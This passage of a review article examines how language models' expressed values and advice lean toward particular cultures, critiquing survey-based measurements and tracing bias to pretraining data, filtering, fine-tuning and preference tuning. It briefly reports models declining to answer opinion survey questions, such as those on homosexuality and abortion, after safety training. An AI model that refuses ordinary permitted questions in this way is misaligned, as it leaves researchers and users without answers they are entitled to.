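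*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested for a milder effect by giving six models the beginning of a text in the dialect and comparing the probabilities of two continuations. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". An assistant with this tendency might change how a co-author sounds without being asked. The test does not show whether newer models still associate the dialect with bad character.

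### Flattened portrayals

Some companies sell simulated users, which are models told to answer as members of a particular group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared simulated users' answers with those of 3,200 people. They tested four models, including GPT-4, on 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and collected 100 written answers for each identity and question.

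Wang and colleagues found that the models often made members of a group sound more alike than they are. Pretraining teaches models to produce likely text, so repeated answers tend to converge on the most common view. On nearly every measure, all four models' answers were less varied than people's. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually fell into only three. When asked to speak as non-binary people, the models often described having their pronouns ignored. Non-binary participants gave more varied accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

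The models also sometimes sounded like outsiders imitating a group. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Training text rarely identifies its author, and a passage that mentions blindness may well be by a sighted person. Prompting with a typical name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to what Black participants had written, but differences remained. Making the output more random did not restore the missing variety, and at the highest setting GPT-4 produced nonsense.

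These were models from 2023, but *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found flattening in a newer one. When simulating Chinese people's opinions on capitalism, DeepSeek-V3 did badly for people with low incomes or no degree. Qwen2.5 scored well on accuracy for both groups, but when the prompt specified a low income, it gave the majority's response 99.89% of the time, whatever else the prompt said about the person, so it left out almost everyone who disagreed.

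### Bias in images and conversations

Models that handle images can also attribute values to people based on their surroundings. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) showed six models pictures of the same person in different religious, national and economic settings and asked what that person's values were. Several models reversed the relationship between income and respect for authority found in the World Values Survey, and including the picture could make the error larger. Some errors appeared only when the person looked Middle Eastern, so averaging over all the pictures would have hidden them.

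Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* that bias should be measured in conversation. They first gave 13 models two standard question-and-answer tests in 22 prompt formats, which differed in details such as whether the options had letters or bullets. In the median case, the format accounted for between 55% and 90% of the variation in a score. One model's score for bias about physical appearance was 57 times as large in one format as in another, and in the opposite direction.

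The researchers then set up discussions between two copies of the same model. They gave one copy an identity, such as a Black physician, and gave the other none. Whenever the two disagreed, the researchers recorded whether either switched to the other's answer in the next round. Across 8 million transcripts, they found that a copy's identity affected how readily both it and the other copy switched. The pattern differed between models but was stable across tests.

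This is closer to a shared assistant than a survey is, because it measures something like influence. But both participants were AI systems, and nobody knows whether an assistant would give way to real colleagues in the same way. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found a related problem in models' summaries, which represented minority opinions less well than others.

### A religious, low-income user in a well-represented country

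Sweden had the highest score of the 30 countries that Wightman and colleagues studied, and Bulgaria had the lowest, 0.09 below it. Adding the religious gap of 0.051 to the income gap of 0.0385 also gives about 0.09. On this rough estimate, a Muslim in Sweden who struggles to live on her household's income could be as far below a financially comfortable Protestant there as Bulgaria is below Sweden.

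The estimate is probably too high. The two gaps overlap if Muslims in the survey were poorer on average, and part of the Protestants' advantage may come from living in northern countries that score well anyway. Adding the two gaps together is otherwise reasonable, because Wightman and colleagues found that accounting for how traits combine barely improved their predictions. They found no sign of an extra penalty for being both poor and religious.

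A low score also doesn't show which of her opinions the models fail to reflect. Wightman and colleagues suspect that much of the religious gap comes from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, on which most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. A model with a low score might still give her good advice about rent or a dispute with her employer.

Someone seeking personal advice may care more about what a model leaves out. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and guilt. None of the questions asked about religion, but 1,125 Americans had rated how much they would expect an answer to refer to it. Only about 8% of the models' answers referred to religion.

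That figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers chose the 150 questions with the largest mismatch from a pool of 343. They also counted an answer giving the age of the universe as an omission because it didn't mention religion. GPT-5.4 received no credit for suggesting a "spiritual advisor" to someone who regretted past mistakes, although the scoring rules accepted any mention of a religious leader. There is still better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is. Across the full pool, models' mentions of religion correlated only weakly with people's expectations (0.26).

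A religious person's particular faith matters too. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models for advice about converting from one religion to another and then about the reverse. On average, the models encouraged people to become Catholics, Sikhs or Bahá'ís and discouraged them from leaving. They did the opposite for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. A single score for "religious people" would average over these differences.

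A user could tell the assistant about herself, but some details might help more than others. *Necessary for What?* (2026) gave models the profiles of real Pew respondents and checked whether the answers differed between groups as they do in the surveys. Differences by income usually went in the right direction, but differences by religion often did not. In the survey, Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement. When the profile included religion, seven models were more likely to give that answer for atheists than for Catholics.

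## Whether survey answers measure a model's values

A closeness score compares answers, but most people who cite one want to know about values. Suppose a model is asked whether greater respect for authority would be a good or a bad thing, and it picks "bad". To conclude that the model promotes independence from authority, a researcher has to make four assumptions:

1. The model would pick "bad" again if someone reworded the question or rearranged the options.
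2. It picks "bad" because of what the question means, and not because of a habit such as choosing the last option.
3. The answer fits with its other answers, so a few questions can stand for a broader value.
4. The same preference appears when a user asks for help with a real problem, such as a disagreement with a manager.

Psychologists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. The first assumption is about reliability and the others are about validity.

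The effect of a model's advice on a person doesn't depend on whether the model can hold values as a person does. An employee who gets unsuitable advice about a manager is equally badly off in either case.

### Changes to the format of a question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the option's number instead of its words. Neither change affects what the question means, but the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

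They also tried a hiring task that did not ask about values directly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 600 pairs. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, their preferences between long-term and short-term orientation changed greatly, but their preferences between attitudes to hierarchy hardly changed. Preferences also depended on whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The effect of these roles is weaker evidence of unreliability, because a coach might have good reasons to prefer a different letter.

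Adding a neutral option can change the result. Mazeika and colleagues used forced-choice questions and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four options without a midpoint, but when they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This shows that the ranking of countries depended on the question format. It doesn't prove that the model is impartial, since a weak preference could still matter in a task where it has to choose.

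Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied forced choice in more detail in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When the prompt listed the options but did not require a choice, five of the ten models picked an option for at most one statement. The researchers read 100 of the replies that did not pick an option. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides.

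Researchers who need a score therefore have to pressure the model to choose an answer. Röttger and colleagues even tried warning models that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die, but the two GPT-4 models still rarely chose an option.

For two models that did comply, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the researchers compared these choices with blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that the models were asked to write with a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any statement, which suggests a general tendency to agree in one format or disagree in the other more than separate changes of opinion.

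Small changes of wording also mattered. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, each model's position on the test moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but always stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado's similar finding that models lean in the same political direction on different questionnaires. These tests can therefore be more reliable for measuring which way a model leans than how far.

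### Noise in positions on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how much of this instability affects the cultural map, which they drew from survey data on 88 countries. They put each of the map's ten questions to their 12 models in 30 versions, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. They also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that control chance in a model's output. For each model and question, they calculated:

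noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 versions. The signal, σ_culture, is the standard deviation between the 12 models' average answers to the question. For example, if σ_seed is 0.5, σ_prompt is 1.0 and σ_culture is 1.2, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2 = 1.25. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

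The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%), and 14 of those 49 had a ratio above 2. Another three pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Median ratio | Questions above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
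| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Bigger models were not always steadier, as GPT-4o and its smaller version show. Claude's ratios are probably too low, because the researchers could not vary its seed and recorded that part of the noise as zero. But adding the two kinds of noise is strict. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above, that would reduce the ratio from 1.25 to 0.93, so fewer than 49 pairs might fail.

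The ratio is also little help in detecting a bias that all the models share. If every model rated the justifiability of homosexuality between 8 and 9, and people in some country averaged 2, the models would all be far from that country's average. But they would differ so little from one another that modest noise could push the ratio above 1. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to doubt that one model is closer to Finland than another is, but a poor reason to doubt that models in general are far from Jordan.

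Evidence of a shared bias depends on how large the noise is relative to the distance between models and countries. The largest shift from a change of tone was 2.4 units, for Mistral-7B. A shift of that size could move a model past several countries, but it is much smaller than the 4.1 units between GPT-4o and Jordan on Tao and colleagues' map. On average, the friendly and combative tones also moved models further into the self-expression half, where all ten models that could be placed already were.

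A low ratio can still hide a model that changes its answers. The question on homosexuality had a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because four models always answered 10 out of 10. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer differed from its first in 25 of the 29 other versions of the question, although most of the changes were small.

Refusals can also keep a model off the map. Llama 3.1-8B has no position because it declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that these questions do much to separate cultures on the map, and that safety training makes models most likely to refuse them. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can add noise too. When the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's wording, "how important is God", the question's median ratio was 1.45 rather than 0.95.

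### Arabic and Chinese models

Tao and colleagues attributed the lean in their results to training data. If they were right, models trained on more Arabic or Chinese text should give answers closer to those of people in Arabic- or Chinese-speaking countries. Nguyen and Ahmad did not find this pattern.

AceGPT-7B, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text, was missing an answer about national pride, so the researchers filled in the middle of the scale to give the model an illustrative position. That position was nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. The three Qwen2.5 models were on the self-expression side like the rest, although their developer had trained them heavily on Chinese text.

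Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the lean may come less from training data than from the survey as researchers have used it with models. That goes further than their evidence. Extra Arabic training may not outweigh what a model learned earlier, and Chinese developers also train on English text. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, so their results don't show how AceGPT would have answered in Arabic. The results are still evidence against the simple idea that a model takes on the values of the market its developers had in mind.

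### Habits of answering

A model can give stable answers for reasons unrelated to its values. Psychologists detect this in people by including statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". Someone who strongly agrees with both is probably not paying attention to what the statements say.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applied this idea to 56 models. A review of the research by Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gives the main figures. Among people, scores on the two kinds of statement correlated negatively (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should if people respond to the meaning. Among models, they correlated positively (0.61 to 0.81). Response habits accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, but only 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

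The tests in that study measured psychological traits, so the figures may not apply to value surveys. But they suggest that the four models that always rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 may have been favouring the top of the scale rather than expressing tolerance, and one question can't show which. A version in which 10 meant "never justifiable" would help to tell the two apart.

Models also tend to give answers that make a good impression. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Salecha and colleagues found that models' answers became more socially desirable as a questionnaire went on, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was larger in more capable models, which suggests that they may be harder to measure with surveys.

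### From a few questions to a whole culture

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few values can represent a culture. They instructed models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores on all six of his dimensions. They then repeated the grouping with fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the groups matched the original ones little better than chance.

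However, the same was true of human answers, so the result mostly shows that cultures are hard to summarise. A model's answers may resemble those of Swedes on hierarchy but not on saving money, and the same can be true of answers from people in another country. Each model also covered only 13 of the countries, so differences between models are mixed with differences between countries.

In a further test, the researchers told models to answer the GlobalOpinionQA questions as people from one of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Better prompts reduced this ratio to 1.94, but a country's answers were still closer, on average, to another country's than to those of a model told to imitate it. Part of the gap probably arises because the test compared a model's single answers with averages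 over thousands of people, and such averages tend to be close to each other.

### From answers to advice

Even a reliable survey answer matters little to users if the model behaves differently when they ask for help. Didenko and colleagues cite the STONIC study, which compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with their free-text writing about specific situations. The median correlation between the two within the same model was only 0.04.

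Surveys don't predict people's choices perfectly either. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), 65 Vietnamese participants answered the ten questions behind the cultural map and then chose between two actions in each of 30 scenarios. Their answers to only some of the questions predicted their choices, though with so few participants, the study could easily have missed weaker links. Still, a mismatch between a model's survey answers and its choices in scenarios doesn't by itself prove that the model is incoherent.

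An alternative to surveying models is to study the advice they give. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support. The prompts represented users from ten countries, and some stated the country or used its language. Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

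Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for each country's values, based on the World Values Survey, from the advice's score. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the country's values. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85), and Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist (−0.43).

These gaps are unreliable because the survey questions do not seem to match the dilemmas. The paper uses question 71 for attitudes to authority, question 75 for women's careers and question 31 for obedience, but the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) describes these questions differently in its survey catalogue. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists question 71 as confidence in the government, and its *World Values Survey* (2023) lists question 75 as confidence in universities. According to IHSN, question 31 is about whether men make better business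 executives than women.

Those three questions supply the country scores for six of the ten dilemmas. The scores suggest that the numbers in the paper are probably not just misprints. On "authority", China has the most collectivist score possible and Mexico the most individualist, which makes more sense if the question measured trust in government. On women's careers, Germany scores as more collectivist than Nigeria.

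The countries' scores and the model's replies are probably also on different scales. The paper explains scores of exactly 1 or 5 as national averages at the end of the survey's scale, but that would require everyone surveyed in Mexico to have given the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the differences between countries to fill the range. If so, a country's 3 and a reply's 3 do not mean the same thing, and we learn little by subtracting one from the other.

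The ratings of the replies do not depend on the survey. When users wrote in English and named their country, the average rating was 3.05 for India, 3.50 for Japan, 3.78 for Nigeria and 4.40 for Germany. The models therefore adapted their advice to the user's country, but the average rating stayed on the individualist side of the midpoint for all nine countries tested this way.

These ratings also call for caution. The two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), and they may share the biases of the models they rated. Their instructions named the user's country, so they might have rated identical advice differently for an Indian and a German. The dilemmas also make individualist advice more likely, because the writers often state what they want, as when the married woman says, "I do not want to give up my career." Without ratings from people in each country, nobody knows whether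 a Nigerian relative, for example, would have advised her differently.

### Choosing between ten cultural answers

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) made models choose between ready-made answers, which avoided the need to score advice. It used 2,182 dilemmas about subjects such as family, work and education, each with ten possible answers, one for each cultural region in GLOBE, a large study of 62 societies. No answer included the name of its region, and the researchers rotated the order so that each region appeared equally often in every position.

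If the 17 models had no preference, they would have chosen each region's answer 10% of the time. The table shows the average for six of the ten regions.

| Region | Share of choices |
| --- | --- |
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| English-speaking countries | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

Every model chose the Nordic answer more often than any other, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The Nordic answer was also the most common choice in all seven subject areas. This fits Tao and colleagues' finding that models sit near Sweden and Finland on the cultural map. It fits less well with an American bias, since models chose the English-speaking answer only slightly more often than chance, and slightly less often than the Sub-Saharan African one.

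The main weakness is that an OpenAI model wrote all ten answers from descriptions of the regions. That model may have made the Nordic answers more balanced or better written, and the other models may have preferred them for that reason. Reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its region, but this doesn't show that people there would choose it. The test was also only in English and allowed only one choice, whereas an assistant could present several options and let the user decide.

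Rahman and Salam still provide better evidence than Jeripity Venkata that the lean affects more than survey answers. Their test had over 200 times as many dilemmas, needed no judge to rate the replies and found the same favourite in every model. It is stronger evidence that the models prefer egalitarian, consensus-seeking advice than that they prefer any country's culture.

### Comparing models across roles and subjects

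Didenko and colleagues designed GYROval to give results that hold when the setting changes. They wrote 224 scenarios covering seven subjects and four roles for the model: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging someone else's behaviour. Each scenario offered two acceptable actions, one of them closer to the secular or "emancipative" end of a value scale (emancipative values favour autonomy, equality and a say in decisions). A model's score was the share of scenarios in which it chose the more secular or emancipative action.

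The researchers ranked 20 models separately within each role and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.74 on the emancipative scale and 0.51 on the secular scale, while four random rankings would give about 0.25. The order was stable at the extremes but much less stable in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was always first or second, while the Russian model T-lite moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale when its role changed.

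The scores changed a good deal with the model's role and the setting of the scenario. Overall, the models chose the secular or emancipative action in 80% of cases when judging someone else's behaviour, but in only 57% when acting as agents. They also chose it more often in family scenarios (76%) than in work scenarios (58%). Translating the scenarios into Russian changed the share by only about three percentage points on average for the 11 models tested in both languages.

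The design has a serious flaw in how it orders the options. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could tell which action was which, the secular or emancipative one came second. The researchers never swapped the order in the main test, and the second option was also longer on average. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore seem emancipative in every role and subject, and its rank would look stable. A small pilot found no large order effects, but the researchers did not record how many scenarios or models it covered.

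GYROval also can't show whose values the models are close to, because no people took the test. Its more useful finding is a gap of more than 20 points between judging and acting. A general preference for the second option does not easily explain this gap, because it would raise a model's scores in all four roles. An assistant used both to comment on a dispute and to carry out tasks could appear to hold different values in each role, and a test of only one role would miss this.

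## How data and training narrow a model's values

The bias in models' answers must enter during training. Developers discard web pages that look low-quality, pretrain the model on the rest, then train it on example conversations and apply preference tuning. Any of these steps could favour some populations over others. Researchers know most about the steps after pretraining, which they can repeat on a small model at modest cost.

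### The languages and countries of web text

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. Common Crawl detects each page's main language automatically. The table uses figures for a snapshot from late 2025 that appear in Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*

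| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1,528 | 44.8% |
| Russian | 253 | 6.1% |
| German | 134 | 6.0% |
| Japanese | 126 | 5.2% |
| Chinese | 1,184 | 5.2% |
| Arabic | 335 | 0.65% |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.19% |
| Hausa | 94 | 0.003% |

German has 31 times as many pages as Hindi, although Hindi has more than four times as many speakers.

The snapshot may not match the web. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts English at about 20% of all web pages and Chinese at about 19%. If those estimates are right, English's share of Common Crawl is more than twice its share of the web, while Chinese's is about a quarter of its share of the web. But W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, which counts websites instead of pages, puts English at 49.5% in August 2026. Skrenta's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that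 Common Crawl is working on better support for languages often overlooked in large web datasets.

A web page's country is harder to identify than its language. Common Crawl assigns pages to continents by the ending of the web address, such as .de for Germany. In 2026, Europe has 29.7% of pages, Asia 8.9%, North America 1.6% and Africa 0.6%. The North American figure is certainly far too low, because most American sites use .com. Another 45% of pages have addresses that end in .com or .net, which people anywhere can register, so nobody can work out North America's true share. It is reasonable to guess that pretraining text is largely North American, but nobody has measured this.

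The link between these shares and a model's values is also weaker than it looks. If text in a language moved a model's values closer to those of the language's speakers, models that are better at the language should also be closer to its speakers' values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. It found the expected pattern for Google's Gemma models, but no consistent relationship across the three model families it compared. The Arabic and Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested do not fit the pattern well either.

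There is better evidence that pretraining affects values in some way, whatever the language mix. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, separate models that learn to predict raters' choices during preference tuning. Developers usually make a reward model by adapting a pretrained language model. One developer had built two with the same preference data, one on Meta's Llama and one on Gemma. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest.

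Christian and colleagues found the same kind of difference across ten reward models and in the pretrained models they were built on. They then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of the difference between models built on Llama and Gemma, and even then models built on Qwen still differed from both.

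Pretraining can leave differences in values that training on raters' judgments does not fully remove. But Meta and Google are both American companies, so "North American data" is a poor explanation for the difference between their models. Preferences between single words also don't show which country's people a model resembles.

### Quality filters

Before pretraining, developers remove spam, duplicates and pages that score low on an automatic quality test. If the test favours pages that resemble edited English prose, it will discard more text by people who write informally, in a dialect or in a second language. This is a plausible cause of the lean in models' values, but there is little evidence for it. Christian and colleagues expect that filtering shapes those values far more than people have recognised, but they did not test this by training models with different filters.

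The closest evidence concerns a later stage of training and a different outcome. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examined two collections of example conversations that developers meant to be in English. About 13% of Tülu was accidentally in other languages, while UltraChat was 99.9% English. The model trained on Tülu got better at finding answers in a passage in six of nine languages, while the model trained on UltraChat got significantly worse in six of the nine.

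The two models had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language filtering. It suggests that strict filtering can reduce the quality of service for people who write in other languages, but it doesn't show any effect on values.

### Example conversations

Between pretraining and preference tuning, most developers use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers to users' requests. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one of two public collections of such examples. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

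The first collection, WildChat, contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. Training on it raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of training. The second collection, Alpaca, consists of tasks and answers generated by an AI model. Training on it barely changed how often the same Llama model was neutral, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think models trained on WildChat learned their neutrality from GPT-3.5, whose answers often didn't take sides.

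Training one model on another's output is common because it is cheap, but it can spread values that nobody chose to include. Liu and colleagues found that a small model picked up a larger model's leanings from its answers, even when the training text contained no opinion questions. This kind of training may be one reason models from different countries give such similar answers, though nobody has traced the similarity to it.

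### The raters

Companies publish little about the people whose preferences they use to train models. According to Ryan and colleagues, the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI reported its raters' demographics, but most developers of later human-written preference datasets have not. PRISM, with participants from 75 countries, is an exception. For most models, outsiders cannot tell how many raters were Nigerian or over 65.

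The rater is often another AI model. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied had learned from GPT-4's choices between answers. One of them, Starling, came with a public reward model, which the researchers tested on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They gave it each of 181 countries as the answer and compared its scores. On average, the reward model ranked the United States above 99.4% of the other countries. Its ranking of foreign countries also closely matched Americans' ratings in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93), even though it had learned from GPT-4's preferences.

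However, the Starling chat model did not adopt these preferences. Its ranking of countries stayed close to that of Mistral, the pretrained model it was built on. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning has little effect on subjects its prompts don't cover, in which case the bias from pretraining remains.

### How tuning can erase a minority view

Suppose a user has a job offer abroad and asks what to do about their parents. Answer A advises the user to decide first and tell them afterwards, and answer B advises asking them before deciding. Of the raters who compare the two, 70% prefer A and 30% prefer B. In the standard method, preference tuning can turn this split into near-unanimity:

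1. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the share of raters who prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
2. To make this share 0.7, the gap between the scores must be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.
3. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is a weight, β, times a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ.
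4. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds of A against B are therefore multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β).
5. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the new odds are e^8.47, which is the same as (0.7/0.3)^10. That is about 4,800 to 1.

Only about one in 4,800 answers would now give the advice that 30% of raters preferred. The reward model predicts the raters' split exactly. The minority view almost disappears in the last two steps, because the model gets the most reward by always giving the higher-scoring answer, and only the penalty limits this.

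The table shows the odds for other majorities and penalty weights, again with equal starting odds.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |

With a weight of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. The starting odds matter less than the weight. Even if the original model had favoured B by 10 to 1, a weight of 0.1 would leave A ahead by about 480 to 1.

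The 70% is also a share of raters, not users. If most raters come from one country, tuning could erase advice that most people elsewhere would prefer.

The calculation assumes that only two answers are possible, that the reward model fits the raters perfectly, and that training continues until it reaches the best solution. It also assumes that each answer gets one score for everybody and that nothing in the prompt suggests who is asking. Real tuning meets none of these assumptions. Developers usually stop training earlier, and reward models keep some of the values of the model they started from, as Christian and colleagues found. A third answer that sets out both options might please both groups of raters and beat both A and B.

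Raters also seldom choose between answers as different as A and B. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so the raters' choices contain little information about values. They tuned models on one such dataset, UltraFeedback, using three methods, and the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.02 to 0.18. They call such changes minimal, which seems too strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Tuning could reshape the models' positions when they used a dataset they had built with a clear contrast in values.

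Liu and colleagues tested how a majority group in the training data affects a model's answers. They picked survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance. With a 70/30 mixture, for example, a typical model sided with the larger group on more than 70% of the questions where it agreed with one of the two.

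This happened even with supervised fine-tuning alone, which uses no reward model or penalty, so the formula above describes only one way a model can lose a minority view. The exaggeration was weaker when training ended with GRPO, which generates several answers and reinforces the highest-scoring ones, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training data, the models still moved toward the larger group, but by less.

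A balanced set of raters may not remove a bias that a model has already learned. Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make models lean toward one party, then tried to remove the lean. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly equal mixture of the two sides succeeded. But equal data barely reduced the lean when they used DPO, a popular method that tunes the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To cancel an extreme lean with DPO, the opposing group had to supply a clear majority of the preferred answers.

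### What tuning did to countries and dialects in 2024

Ryan and colleagues compared nine small models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families before and after tuning. The models are old now, but the study is useful because outsiders cannot make this comparison with most commercial systems.

The opinion test used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points more similar to Nigerians' than to Americans', but the chat version's were 3.5 points more similar to Americans'. The gap in favour of Americans over Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and over Chinese people from 1.4 to 3.1. The other models changed in similar ways, while similarity to Germans' and Australians' answers, relative to Americans', hardly changed.

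In the dialect test, models read transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word to another, and had to guess the word. Before tuning, they did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Supervised fine-tuning raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points for Americans, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Preference tuning then made little difference. Overall, accuracy improved for all three groups, but the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

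### The country a model chooses when nobody names one

If American data and raters fully explained a model's bias, a model that had to pick a country would presumably pick the United States. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested this with 31,680 questions, 1,320 in each of 24 languages. The questions covered 66 subjects, from etiquette to labour law, and did not specify a place, as in "What is the dominant religion (in region/place)?" Eight models answered them, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and GPT-4o-mini listed the countries mentioned in each answer.

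On average, 66% of the answers referred to a country where the prompt's language is official. Among other countries, Japan was mentioned most often, followed by the United States. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned each country; one answer could mention several.

| Prompt language | Countries where it is official | Japan | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 31% | 27% | 19% |
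| Russian | 36% | 13% | 6% |
| Chinese | 48% | 20% | 14% |
| Korean | 59% | 10% | 12% |
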